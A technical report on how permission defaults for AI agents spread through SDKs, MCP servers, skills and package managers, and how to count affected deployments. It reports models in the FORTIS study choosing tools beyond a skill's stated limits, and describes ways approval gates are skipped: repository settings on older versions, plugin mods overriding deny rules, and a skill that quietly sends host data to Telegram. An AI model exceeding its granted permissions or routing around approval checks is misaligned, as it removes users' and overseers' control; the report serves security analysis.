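# How agent permission defaults spread through plugin and package ecosystems

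## Agents, plugins, packages and permission defaults

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. These actions can range from reading a file to deleting a database. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. A surrounding program, the host application, decides whether to execute the request. Examples of host applications include Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a chat program with access to someone's calendar.

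Every host application needs a rule for which tool calls run immediately, which wait for a person and which never run. The user may never write this rule, because the author of the application, of its underlying toolkit or of an add-on has already written one. A permission default is the setting that applies when nobody further down the chain chooses another. Because developers build software largely by reusing other people's, one default can govern a great many deployments (installed and configured copies of an agent in use) whose owners never saw it. How many deployments inherit a default, how long they keep it after its author changes it, and how much the author can do about that are empirical questions. Answering them takes some knowledge of how an agent checks permissions and how code gets from its author to the machines that run it.

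### The path of a tool call

When a developer asks Claude Code to check that a change hasn't broken anything, the model may decide to run the project's tests and request the shell tool with the command `npm test`. Before running anything, Claude Code checks the request against its permission rules. If the session is in Manual mode and no rule covers the command, Claude Code stops and shows a prompt. In Anthropic's documentation example, the prompt shows the command with a short description and offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way; yes, and switch to a different mode; and no. If the developer answers yes, Claude Code runs the command and passes the output back to the model, which continues its work. A step that stops a tool call until a person allows it is an approval gate.

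The host application's code checks permissions. Telling the model to be careful may change what the model tries, but Anthropic points out that this does not change what Claude Code allows. Each permission default is therefore a line of code or a value in a file, and it can spread like other software when people copy that file.

A default determined whether our developer saw a prompt. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place, and in `bypassPermissions` mode nearly everything runs without a prompt. The same request could therefore need a person's approval in one session and run without it in another. A user who has configured nothing gets whichever mode the program starts in. Older versions of Claude Code started in Manual mode. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans normally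 started in auto mode, and Anthropic has since made auto mode the usual start for interactive sessions on every plan.

Developers who build their own agents also receive defaults. Many start from a software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code that implements a protocol or service. Anthropic's Agent SDK puts each tool call through up to six steps. It checks hooks (scripts the developer has attached) first, then rules that deny, rules that force a question, the session's permission mode, and rules that allow. If none of these settles the matter, the SDK calls a function the developer wrote, which might ask a user. If the developer wrote no such function and set no rules or mode, current versions of Claude Code deny any call that needs approval and has not received it, according to Anthropic. Reading a file inside the working directory needs no approval, so it goes ahead.

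AI SDK, a TypeScript toolkit for building agents, has the opposite default. According to its manual page *Tool Approvals*, a tool with an `execute` function runs automatically when the model calls it, and a developer who wants to require approval has to configure the `toolApproval` setting. Two developers could therefore write equally little permission code and, without either making a decision about it, end up with one agent that refuses to overwrite a file and another that overwrites it.

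### Packages, version ranges and lockfiles

A package is a bundle of code that its author publishes under a name and version number so that others can reuse it. A registry is a server that stores packages, and a package manager is a tool that fetches them. For JavaScript, npm is both. For Java, Maven is the package manager and its central repository is the registry.

The npm manual page *package-locks* gives an example with three packages, in which A needs B and B needs C. Suppose that A is a chat application, B is a toolkit for handling tool calls, and C is a small library containing the line that decides whether to ask before a tool runs. B is a direct dependency of A because A's author declared it. C is a transitive dependency because A uses it only through B. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) also uses this standard term. Dependency depth is the number of links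 between a program and a package it relies on, so C is at depth two. A's author may well never have opened C, or heard of it.

Authors usually declare a range of acceptable versions. A version number has three parts, for major, minor and patch releases. In npm, `~1.0.4` allows later patch releases in the 1.0 series, while `^1.0.4` also allows new minor releases such as 1.1.0, but not a major release such as 2.0.0. In the three-package example, A accepts any version of B below 0.1.0, and B accepts any version of C below 0.1.0. A first installation of A brings in B 0.0.1 and C 0.0.1. If B's author then publishes 0.0.2, the next fresh installation of A includes it, even if A's author changes nothing.

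A's author can prevent this by pinning B, which means naming one exact version instead of a range. This doesn't fix the version of C, because the range for C is in B's declaration, which somebody else wrote. A new release of C will still arrive with the next fresh installation, even though B has stayed the same.

The usual remedy is a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in the tree, transitive ones included. Later installations reproduce that tree until someone updates it. But the protection does not travel. Under the rules in npm's *package-lock.json*, an author cannot publish this file with a package, and npm ignores it anywhere except in the root project, the one a developer is actually working on. If A is itself a package that others install, A's lockfile does nothing for them. (npm does have a publishable variant, which it recommends mainly for command-line tools.)

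Suppose C's author changes the default, so that version 0.0.1 runs tools without asking and version 0.0.2 asks first. Fresh installations get the safer behaviour without anyone requesting it. A careful team that uses a lockfile to avoid surprises keeps the old behaviour, possibly for years. If C's author had instead loosened the default, the lockfile would have protected that team, and fresh installations would have got the less safe behaviour without anyone requesting it.

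### Frameworks, MCP servers and skills

An agent framework is software that developers build agents on, and it includes the code that decides which actions may run. B in the example is a toy framework. Some SDKs, such as the Agent SDK and the AI SDK, are frameworks in this sense, while others only format messages and don't handle permissions. Developers mostly get frameworks and SDKs as packages, so everything above about ranges, pinning and lockfiles applies to them.

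Code also spreads when developers copy examples from manuals. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to the company's Agents SDK, the sample program marks an order-cancelling tool as needing approval, and the run pauses when the tool is called. The next few lines then approve every pending call in a loop, with no person involved. The loop demonstrates the mechanics, and a developer would have to replace it with code that asks a person for approval. Elsewhere, OpenAI sets `require_approval` to "never" in sample code that connects to a public, read-only documentation server, and advises using approvals when sharing sensitive data. The setting is sensible for that server, but a developer who pastes the code and swaps in another server's address may leave it unchanged, and no package manager would record that this had happened.

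Plugins are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. One of the two kinds that have become common is the MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, which servers provide. In the example in MCP's *Tools* (2026), the host sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a tool named `get_weather`, with its description and required input (a location). The model picks the tool, the host sends `tools/call` with "New York", and the server returns the temperature and conditions.

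The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves it to the host to add any approval step between the model's choice of a tool and the `tools/call` message. The specification says a person "SHOULD" be able to deny calls, which in technical standards is weaker than "MUST", and it does not mandate any particular way of involving the user. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) compares two chat programs that handle approval differently. NextChat, which uses an official MCP SDK, passes the model's request straight to the server and writes a log entry. ChatMCP, which has its own hand-written client, shows a dialog that the user must accept or cancel before anything runs.

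Majeed and colleagues usefully treat MCP servers as dependencies, though they note two limits to the comparison. A developer writes the calls to an ordinary library into the program, while the model decides when to use a server's tools. Package managers also have a standard file for declaring dependencies, but MCP does not, so each application lists its servers in its own way.

The other common plugin is the skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads and follows. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes installing a skill as copying its folder to where the agent looks for it. The skill then works with whatever access the agent's session already has. Its author may include a field called `allowed-tools`, which approves the listed tools in advance. The name is misleading because the field does not restrict the skill to those tools. In at least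 one major agent, it removes the confirmation prompts for them and leaves every other tool callable as before. Every repository that installs the skill also gets the pre-approval, so this permission default is, unusually, set by someone who built neither the application nor its framework. Because the installed skill is a plain copy, it has no version range through which it could later receive a corrected field.

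### How a default differs from a flaw

Much of the evidence about inheritance in package ecosystems concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws in particular releases that an attacker could exploit. They are convenient to study because a known flaw gets an identifier in a public database, usually with a list of affected versions and, in time, a fixed version. Researchers can then work out which packages depend on an affected release, at what depth, and how long each takes to move to the fix. A permission default would spread through the same dependency links, but a change to a default seldom gets an identifier or an advisory.

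The analogy has a limit that affects nearly every number one might borrow. A flaw in C stays until someone patches C, upgrades it or stops using it, but any layer can replace a default. B can switch C's setting to "ask first", and A can switch it back. For example, AI SDK's documentation describes a companion library for chat platforms that marks its tools for writing data as needing approval, but a `toolApproval` rule set by the agent's developer overrides that marking. A complete count of everything that depends on C is therefore a fair measure of where a flaw is present, but only an upper limit on where a default applies.

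Installing the fixed release of C removes the flaw, but a new release with a new default may change nothing for a user whose old choice is saved on disk. According to Anthropic, when a user answers "don't ask again" to a shell command such as `npm test`, Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file and applies it to later sessions in that repository. Anthropic also says that a user whose personal settings specify Manual as the starting mode will keep starting in Manual after the built-in default changes to auto, unless another settings file takes precedence. On some plans, Claude Code asks once whether to switch and leaves the setting alone if the user declines. The saved setting preserves the stricter behaviour in this case, but a saved approval can also preserve looser behaviour after the vendor tightens its default.

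Estimating how far a default reaches requires four quantities. The first is the number of deployments that contain the software. The second is the replacement rate, *s*, the share of cases in which a given layer replaces the setting it received with its own. Combining the rates for all layers gives the inherited share, *q*, the share of deployments in which the original default survives every layer. The third is update lag, the time between a new release and its installation downstream, and *U(t)* is the share of deployments updated by time *t*. The fourth, *g*, is the share of updated deployments that keep the old value because a person or program stored it. Vulnerability research offers plenty of evidence on dependency links and update lag but much less on replacement and stored settings, because users can't override a flaw by changing a setting. Evidence on those two has to come from agent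 software itself.

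## Finding which layer sets an agent's permissions

To count how many deployments inherit a default, a researcher first has to find out which permissions each deployment runs with and who chose them. This information is seldom in one place, because several layers may each supply a value and some of those values have no effect.

The first step is to record the exact version of the program and how someone starts it (in a terminal, from a code editor, from a script or in the cloud), because either can change the result. The second is to list every layer that could set a permission (protocol, SDK, framework, host application, plugins, files in the repository, organisation policy and the user's own settings) and note what each one sets, even if that is nothing. The third is to apply the product's order of precedence, which determines which layer's value applies when several set the same thing.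 The last is to test the answer by asking the agent to do something harmless that should trigger a permission prompt.

Only settings that software enforces belong on the list. That excludes CLAUDE.md, a project file of instructions to the model. *Claude Code COMPLETE* (Soldani, 2026), a handbook checked against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026, classifies the file as advice.

### The order of precedence in Claude Code

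Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks five sources of settings, from strongest to weakest:

1. managed settings, which an organisation deploys to its members
2. settings that someone passes on the command line, with `--settings`, for one session
3. the project local file, `.claude/settings.local.json`, which holds one person's settings for one project
4. the shared project file, `.claude/settings.json`, which teammates receive with the repository
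5. the user file, `~/.claude/settings.json`, which holds one person's settings for every project

A file that comes with a repository therefore overrides a user's global preferences. The user can override the team's value in the project local file.

For the starting permission mode, a `--permission-mode` flag comes before all the settings files in the order of precedence, and the built-in default comes after them. If an organisation sets only a starting mode, people can still switch to another mode during the session. Anthropic says the organisation also has to set `disableAutoMode` to remove auto mode.

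Claude Code pools the allow, ask and deny permission rules from all its settings files, unless the organisation has set it to use only managed rules. It checks the deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and the first match decides, even if another matching rule is more specific. In Soldani's example, a rule denying every `aws` command blocks `aws s3 ls` even if another rule explicitly allows it. An ordinary deny rule applies in every mode, including `bypassPermissions`.

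For a few security settings, the stricter value applies wherever it is set. For instance, if any file sets Claude Code to block reads outside the working directories, Claude Code blocks them even when the organisation's managed settings turn the block off.

### What a repository file can and cannot switch on

A repository's settings arrive with its code, and a stranger may have written both. Anthropic's rules accordingly let these files tighten permissions more easily than loosen them. Deny and ask rules in the shared file apply immediately, while allow rules wait until the user has said that they trust the folder. The two riskiest starting modes, `auto` and `bypassPermissions`, do not take effect from either project file. (The milder `acceptEdits` does. It lets the agent edit files in the working directory, and run common file commands such as `mv` and `rm` there, without asking.)

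This restriction is fairly recent for `bypassPermissions`. According to Anthropic, versions before 2.1.257 accepted that value from any settings file, so on an old installation a cloned repository could switch off nearly all the prompts.

If a repository file sets the permission mode to `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code starts in Manual. If the file sets it to `auto`, Claude Code ignores the value and uses the built-in default, skipping the user file. In current interactive sessions, that default is normally auto mode. Under Anthropic's stated rules, a user who chose Manual for all projects could therefore open a repository that sets `auto` and start in auto mode anyway. Starting with `--permission-mode manual` or setting Manual in the project local file avoids this.

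Repositories can also list MCP servers. Soldani reports that each user has to approve a project's server in an interactive session. A script that runs `claude -p`, the program's non-interactive form, loads the server without approval.

### One session worked through

Suppose a developer on a Team plan opens Claude Code 2.1.322 in a terminal, inside a repository cloned from a colleague. The developer trusts the folder and passes no flags. The settings in this table are invented, but they combine according to Anthropic's rules.

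| Layer | What it sets | Result in this session |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Protocol (MCP) | Recommends that a person be able to deny tool calls | No effect; the host application decides |
| SDK | Nothing in a terminal session | None |
| Framework and host application (both Claude Code) | Start in auto mode | The repository file replaces it |
| Plugin (a skill) | Pre-approve the tool that fetches web pages | No prompt for that tool in the turn that uses the skill |
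| Repository file | Start in `acceptEdits`; deny reading `.env` | Both apply |
| Organisation policy | Ask before `git push` | Applies |
| User | Start in Manual; allow `git push`, saved from an earlier "don't ask again" | Neither has any effect |

If the developer asks for a bug fix and a push, Claude Code edits the source files without asking, even though the developer's settings specify Manual mode. It refuses to read the `.env` file, which typically holds passwords and keys. It then stops for approval before `git push`, because the organisation's ask rule overrides the developer's saved approval. The colleague who wrote the repository file chose the starting mode, which overrode both Anthropic's default and the developer's preference.

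The same developer would get different permissions in the VS Code extension or a cloud session. According to Soldani, the extension never reads a repository's files for the starting mode, so a conversation there would start in Manual unless the developer had picked another mode in the extension. A cloud session on this repository would read the repository's file and ignore the user's. It also would not apply the ask rule on `git push` if the organisation had delivered its policy as a file on the laptop, since only policy from Anthropic's online console or a similar server reaches the cloud.

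Each row should record both the value and who set it. A user whose own file sets `auto` currently gets the same behavior as one who has set nothing, but if Anthropic changed the built-in default, only the second user's sessions would change. Counting both as inheriting the default would overstate how many users a correction to it could reach.

Claude Code's `/status` command lists the settings files that it loaded, but Anthropic notes that it doesn't show which file supplied each value, so someone has to open the files to find out. `claude doctor` lists the entries that Claude Code rejected.

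### What a plugin inherits

A plugin mostly uses the permissions of the agent it joins. Claude Code blocks the obvious ways for a plugin to choose its own. A plugin can ship settings, but according to Anthropic's *plugins reference* only the `agent` and `subagentStatusLine` keys take effect, so a starting permission mode written there would do nothing. For security reasons, Anthropic also stops agents shipped in plugins from setting a permission mode. A subagent, a helper that the main agent starts, must run in the main session's mode if that mode is `acceptEdits`, `auto` or `bypassPermissions`.

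Plugins can still affect permissions by running code. They may contain hooks, which can approve tool calls, and mods, which run inside Claude Code. Soldani describes a case in which a mod installed on an individual account on an unmanaged machine can approve a call that the user's own deny rule refuses. With managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login, the deny rule holds. The plugin layer can therefore matter most for people who have no administrator to check it.

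Skills are simpler but can do just as much, because they work with the authority that the session already has. To estimate how much of that authority skills use, Pandey and colleagues took 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026 and had a language model read every file. Half contained evidence that they could run shell commands, 31% that they could write files, and 13% that they could access credentials. The sample excluded the most popular skills and the unused ones, so these are not rates for the marketplaces as a whole.

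Hardly any of this appears in `allowed-tools`, the optional list of tools that a skill pre-approves. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers the researchers could parse, only 770 (13%) declared any tools, and 59% of those left out something the skill could do. The list cannot express access to credentials or environment variables. Pandey and colleagues contrast this with Android apps and browser extensions, whose developers tended to request too many permissions. Those platforms enforced permissions, so an app missing a permission it needed would not work. A skill can still use a tool left off its list, but the user may be prompted to approve it.

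### SkillScope and excess privilege

An agent that is able to run a command may run it when the user has no reason to expect it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, built a tool to find this behaviour. Their example is a skill called deep-work, which records periods of concentrated work and charts them. If a user asks for the last seven days, the skill needs only to read its local records and draw the chart. But its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, and to collect host identifiers, network settings and command history to send out.

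SkillScope covers sensitive actions: reading private data, sending data out, running commands and changing stored state. Such an action counts as over-privileged for a request if the request did not authorise it or the task still succeeds without it. Uploading a report could therefore be legitimate when a user asked to share it but over-privileged when the user asked only to see it.

The tool first maps the skill's written instructions and code into a single graph of actions, and picks out those that don't fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates plausible user requests from the graph. For each request, it checks whether the user authorised the suspect action, and replays the skill without that action to see whether the task still succeeds. Finally, it rewrites the skill so that a confirmed excess action runs only when the request calls for it. In tests, this cut the number of excess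 actions by 88.56%, and all the legitimate tasks still succeeded.

Wu and colleagues collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable ones. The first stage flagged 8,328 of these, and the second confirmed 6,590, or 9.6% of the skills kept.

Many of the 6,590 skills that SkillScope flagged may be false alarms. The researchers tested it on 200 skills they had labelled by hand, half of them over-privileged, and it scored 94.53% on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The only whole numbers that give that score are 95 correct detections, 5 misses and 6 false alarms. Clean skills make up the great majority of a marketplace, so even a 6% false alarm rate would account for many of the flags. If the same error rates applied to all 68,312 skills, about 2,800 of them, or 4%, would be over-privileged. This correction is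 rough, because six cases are too few to pin down an error rate and the clean skills in the test may have been unusually hard to judge. A fair estimate seems to be between 4% and 10%.

With either figure, the host's starting mode matters because the excess actions run on the session's authority. In Manual mode, deep-work's message to Telegram would normally produce a prompt. In auto mode, a classifier would judge it, and in `bypassPermissions` mode, it would go out without either check.

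The limits written in a skill's text offer weak protection. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a skill's full instructions, including its limits, and a list of all the available tools, then asked them to choose tools for 1,543 requests. The models often exceeded the limits, and between 44% and 61% of the time they chose tools beyond the minimum needed. The scoring was strict, since one harmless extra tool counted as excess, and some of the models, including GPT-5.5, now have successors.

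### Starting modes of other agents

Claude Code's documentation describes its order of precedence in unusual detail. For many other products, outsiders have to find the starting mode by using the product. Michael and Roesner (2026) did this for five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026, as reported in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They set up each agent with a new account in a clean environment, looked through the menus and granted a few permissions. They then asked each agent to do tasks such as sending an email, and repeated the tasks under each available setting. The table compares their findings with Claude Code's documented defaults.

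| Agent | What it does, or did, before anyone changes the permission settings | As of |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, interactive | Has a classifier review actions | November 2026 |
| Claude Code, scripts and Agent SDK | Denies calls that need approval and haven't received it | November 2026 |
| Claude chatbot | Asked the user, but let some calls through without asking | May–July 2026 |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Asked the user, for example before deleting files in a folder | May–June 2026 |
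| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked the user about every action that had a permission setting | May–June 2026 |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Acted in a remote browser without asking, and offered no permission settings for it | May–June 2026 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Asked the user; automatic review was off | May–June 2026 |

The Claude Code rows have exceptions. For example, interactive sessions start in Manual if a settings file turns off auto mode or if the organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

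The two rows for Anthropic's other apps may already be out of date. Anthropic said in an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in "most Claude apps" on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The OpenAI rows may also be out of date, since they record what two researchers saw over a few weeks in products that change often. It is safer to test the current app before relying on any of these rows.

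The procedure ends with a test because an agent's behaviour can differ from the setting shown in its menu. With email drafting set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created a draft without asking, and the browser log marked the call as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic.

Five of the 21 research systems in the same survey have no starting mode to record because they predict a policy from context, such as the user's request, and never ask the user to specify one. Two people running identical code with no settings could get different permissions because they asked for different things. For these systems, the layer to record is the component that generates the policy. Only three of the 21 rely on the user to approve actions as they come up, whereas four of the five commercial agents did so at least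 some of the time.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to read the documentation for another version. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, told developers to turn the mode on with a flag. That was correct at the time, but auto mode became the default for some plans on 14 August 2026 and for Enterprise plans with version 2.1.283. An Enterprise developer on version 2.1.282 who reads the November documentation carelessly will expect auto mode and get Manual.

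The command `claude --version` shows which description applies. It is worth running even on a machine that seems up to date, because copies installed through the package managers Homebrew and WinGet do not update themselves by default. Soldani's own handbook went out of date within three months. The August edition said that the agents Claude Code starts for a large automated workflow always run in `acceptEdits`. By November, those agents followed the ordinary rules for subagents, so their mode depended partly on the session's mode.

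A second mistake is to take a recommended setting for the default. Anthropic publishes a table of common setups that suggests `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off nearly every check, for fully unattended work inside a container. If the user doesn't type that flag or choose a mode through another setting, the same unattended run starts in Manual mode and denies whatever needs approval. A researcher who copied the table into a list of defaults would record almost the opposite of what happens. The setting names add to the confusion because Claude Code's settings files use `default` as the value for Manual mode, although the built-in default for interactive sessions is now `auto`.

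Templates are also easy to overlook. Many projects start as a copy of another project, and if the copy includes a `.claude/settings.json` file, the starting mode in that file overrides both the vendor's default and the user's general preference. The new owner may never have opened the file. Copied policies can also fail to work as described. The first edition of Soldani's handbook included a sample company policy meant to restrict the sources of plugins and MCP servers. One line used a value that Claude Code does not accept, and another allowed only servers on a managed list, which the sample did not include. An administrator who pasted the sample would have had to compare Claude Code's behaviour with the file to find out which policy was actually in effect.

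## Counting the deployments a default could reach

To estimate how far a default reaches, a researcher starts with *N*, the number of deployments that contain the software. Nobody publishes *N*, but registries and vendors publish counts of things that are easier to observe, such as downloads. The researcher has to pick the count that most closely tracks running copies and estimate its likely error.

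Which deployments count toward *N* depends on who set the default. Claude Code's starting mode for interactive sessions matters only where people use the program interactively, so *N* excludes machines that only run `claude -p` from a script. For a default in an SDK, *N* is the number of running copies of all programs that include the SDK. For a skill that pre-approves tools, it is the number of installed copies of the skill. Deployments whose owners have replaced the default stay in *N* because the inherited share, *q*, removes them later, and leaving them out here would exclude them twice.

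| Count | Why it may be too high | Why it may be too low |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Downloads | Build servers, mirrors and repeat installations | Cached installations, copied images, other ways to install |
| Dependent packages | Packages that nobody runs | Private programs and indirect dependents |
| Public repositories | Catalogues, demonstrations, abandoned projects | Private repositories, many users of one repository |
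| Registry entries | Placeholders, the same project on several registries | Unlisted projects, many installations of one entry |
| Internet scans | One server at several addresses | Local servers, private networks, servers offline that day |
| Vendors' user figures | Several products in one total | Several installations per user, unattended runs |

### Downloads

npm records a download whenever its servers successfully send out a package file. According to npm's *numeric precision matters*, the total includes automated build servers, mirrors that copy the registry, and robots that fetch every package to analyse it. It leaves out installations that use a copy already in a local cache, and in 2016 npm put those at about 66% of all installations. The company recommended treating downloads as a rough sign of popularity and warned that they are not a number of users.

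Suppose 50 developers at a company each install an agent SDK once. The company also tests its product 200 times a day in disposable containers, which download the SDK again each time. After a month, npm has recorded about 6,050 downloads, 6,000 of which left no lasting deployment. If the company then copies an image of the product onto 1,000 servers, npm records no more downloads, although the number of deployments has risen from 50 to 1,050.

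The number of deployments is *N* = *D*/*d*, where *D* is weekly downloads and *d* is average weekly downloads per deployment, but *d* is usually unknown. Amplifying (2026), a site that tracks coding agents, listed 22.6 million weekly npm downloads of Claude Code in June 2026. That would mean about 3.2 million deployments if the average deployment downloaded the program daily, or about 90 million if it did so every four weeks. Neither figure would include people who used Anthropic's own installer, which was already the preferred route.

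Some downloads involve no user. The security company Tenable published test packages on npm and reported in *Download pumping* that each new version received between 136 and 158 automated downloads on average. These barely change the count for a popular SDK, but an obscure plugin with a new release every day could show about 950 downloads a week without a single user. Attackers have exploited this by uploading 724 versions of a malicious package called ambar-src, which reached about 50,000 downloads. Tenable also faked 17,000 downloads of a test package in about an hour from an ordinary laptop.

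Download counts can also understate deployments. Swierzy et al. (2025), in *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, point out that a widely deployed project may have few recent downloads. Old, stable software that nobody reinstalls would look unpopular, yet its deployments are likely to have old defaults.

Python's registry, PyPI, offers a partial remedy because its logs record which installer requested each file. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) used these records to exclude known bots and mirrors before analysing downloads. Filtering by installer would still leave in downloads from build servers that use the same installer as people.

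Downloads are more useful for showing growth than for counting deployments. In December 2025 the MCP Protocol Blog reported 97 million monthly downloads of MCP SDKs and 10,000 active servers. On 28 July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog put downloads of the four main SDKs at close to half a billion a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reported more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Use has plainly grown a great deal, but the December figures amount to nearly 10,000 monthly downloads for every active server. Host applications and private servers also use the SDKs, which explains some of that ratio, and repeat installations probably explain much of the rest.

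### Dependent packages and public repositories

A package's dependents are the packages that declare a need for it. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) reports, citing npm's support team, that the number of dependents shown on npm's website covered only direct runtime dependents. In the earlier example, where application A uses toolkit B and B uses library C, C would show one dependent however many applications used B. The count would also leave out private programs.

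Researchers also use dependencies to identify MCP servers. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected npm packages with "mcp" in their names and kept those that depend on a known MCP SDK, reasoning that every server must use one. That assumption seems too strong, since Majeed and colleagues found that 18.9% of application projects used their own MCP code, and some server developers have presumably done the same.

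Skills have no central registry, so the widest counts come from public repositories. For *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in July 2026 for SKILL.md, the file that every skill contains. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so they split the search by file size into slices small enough to retrieve in full. They found 3,797,117 files in 282,200 repositories. GitHub's own estimate for the same search was about 349,000 files, roughly one-eleventh of what they found.

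Only 1,877,981 of those files had distinct contents, and the other 50.5% were exact copies. An estimate of a default's reach should include the copies, since each is another place from which an agent could load the same pre-approval. Most studies remove them, as they should when the subject is what skill authors write. Counting exact matches would still miss copies in which someone kept the `allowed-tools` line but changed a word elsewhere in the file.

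The number of repositories can still differ from the number of deployments, because thirty developers may work in one repository and load its skills, while a large collection may sit unused. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) collected 138,133 unique skills from 20,556 repositories, and a single repository supplied 17,284 of them. No ordinary project needs that many skills, so most of those files are probably weak evidence of what anyone runs.

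The number of skills has risen very quickly, though the published figures count skills in different places. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of how much skills help agents, gives the largest figure.

| Date | Number of skills | What it covers | Reported by |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| December 2025 | 15,082 | One marketplace | Pandey and colleagues |
| A month later | 73,193 | The same marketplace | Pandey and colleagues |
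| By March 2026 | 238,180 | Unique skills on three distribution platforms and GitHub | Pandey and colleagues |
| April 2026 or later | 2,014,000 | GitHub, marketplaces and partners | *SkillsBench* |
| July 2026 | 1,877,981 | Distinct skill files in public GitHub repositories | Destefanis and colleagues |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable, and they show nearly fivefold growth in a month. The apparent fall at the end doesn't mean that skills disappeared, because the *SkillsBench* total includes 1,773,213 marketplace listings. *SkillsBench* also removed duplicates only within each source, so a skill on both GitHub and a marketplace counts twice.

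### Registry entries for MCP servers

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole official MCP registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers. They had 72,606 version records between them, so a researcher who counted records instead of servers would overstate the total more than threefold. Some entries lead nowhere. Of the 17,190 servers with a usable GitHub link, 2,548 pointed to a repository that no longer existed at that address. (Entries may also change silently from one version to the next, which affects how long a default lasts more than it affects *N*.)

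Unofficial marketplaces list more servers, but their listings overlap heavily. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, crawled six of them between July and September 2025. The six totals add up to 47,426 server entries. Matching entries by repository address, description, author and licence reduced these to 16,950 different servers. Removing unchanged forks, empty placeholders and other low-value projects left 8,060, about 17% of the original sum.

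The last step, filtering, can make the estimate of a default's reach too low. Empty placeholders should be removed because they cannot run, but the filtering rules also targeted projects with no commits for a year. Somebody may still be running some of those projects, and abandoned servers are the least likely to receive a corrected default.

### Scanning for servers on the internet

A scan counts only the servers that answer. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) ran four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026. A program collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including npm, GitHub, MCP directories, public logs of website certificates, and Censys, a search engine for internet-connected machines. The program sent each address the opening message of an MCP session and counted it as a server if the reply contained a protocol version and a list of capabilities.

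The largest run began with 4,110 candidates. Across all four runs, Padilla confirmed 640 different servers, then tested 414 of them for security weaknesses with a second program. The work led to 68 security advisories. It also turned up 687 tools across the 640 servers that could run shell commands and, according to Padilla, required no authentication.

Of the 414 servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way to sign in and grant limited access. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key, so these servers were not necessarily open to anyone. In the one run for which Padilla reports the figure, 106 of 464 servers (23%) exposed tools without requiring any credential. The sample also over-represents open servers, because those that rejected every probe were not tested.

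The four runs confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers. The count more than tripled between the second and third runs while the list of candidates grew by only 13%, so the increase probably has more to do with the scanner than with MCP. Three days after the third run, 193 of its 464 servers (41.6%) no longer responded. Padilla attributes this mainly to temporary deployments, such as previews and test runs, but also mentions laptops losing their connection, so some of the missing servers may have come back. Either way, a single day's scan is a poor measure of how many servers run over a month.

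Censys listed about 21,000 public MCP endpoints in May 2026, far more than Padilla confirmed. The official registry's similar total of 21,643 servers is a coincidence. Censys counts network addresses, while the registry counts names, and 73.1% of the registry's version records list a package for people to download and run themselves.

Network scans cannot find most local MCP servers. The host application usually starts a local server as a process on the same computer and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, so a scanner has no network address to contact. Padilla thinks local servers may be the majority. Scans also cannot detect the host application's permission mode, since a copy of Claude Code on a laptop does not expose that setting to the internet.

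Anyone repeating the scan would also have to change the test, because the version of MCP released on 28 July 2026, four days after Padilla's last run, dropped the opening exchange that the scanner relied on. The existing test could miss a server that supports only the new version.

### Vendors' user figures

For a host application, the vendor's number of users is often the closest available count. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly active users of Codex on 2 June 2026. In August, *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reported that the head of Codex had confirmed 20 million active users.

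Codex may not have grown fourfold in under three months, because the August figure may also cover ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for research and office tasks. OpenAI began announcing a joint total for the two products in July. The news site Phoenix (凤凰网) complained in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) that the company had not explained whether "active" meant in a day, a week or some other period. Huxiu cites internal OpenAI data, obtained by CNBC, showing about 20 million weekly users for the company's coding and work agents combined.

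Anthropic has disclosed less about Claude Code. In February, Willison (2026) quoted a company statement that weekly active users had doubled since 1 January, but it did not include the starting figure. In June, Amplifying noted that Anthropic still did not publish the number of weekly active users.

The number of users and the number of deployments can differ even when the definition is clear, so researchers need to state which one they are estimating. One developer may use an agent in a terminal, a code editor and the cloud, with a different starting mode in each, and one company account may run it on a hundred build machines. The difference is larger for remote MCP servers. Anthropic says its directory lists over 950 servers and that millions of people use them every day. A default inside one of those servers can be counted as one deployment but may affect a very large number of users.

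### When many servers share a library

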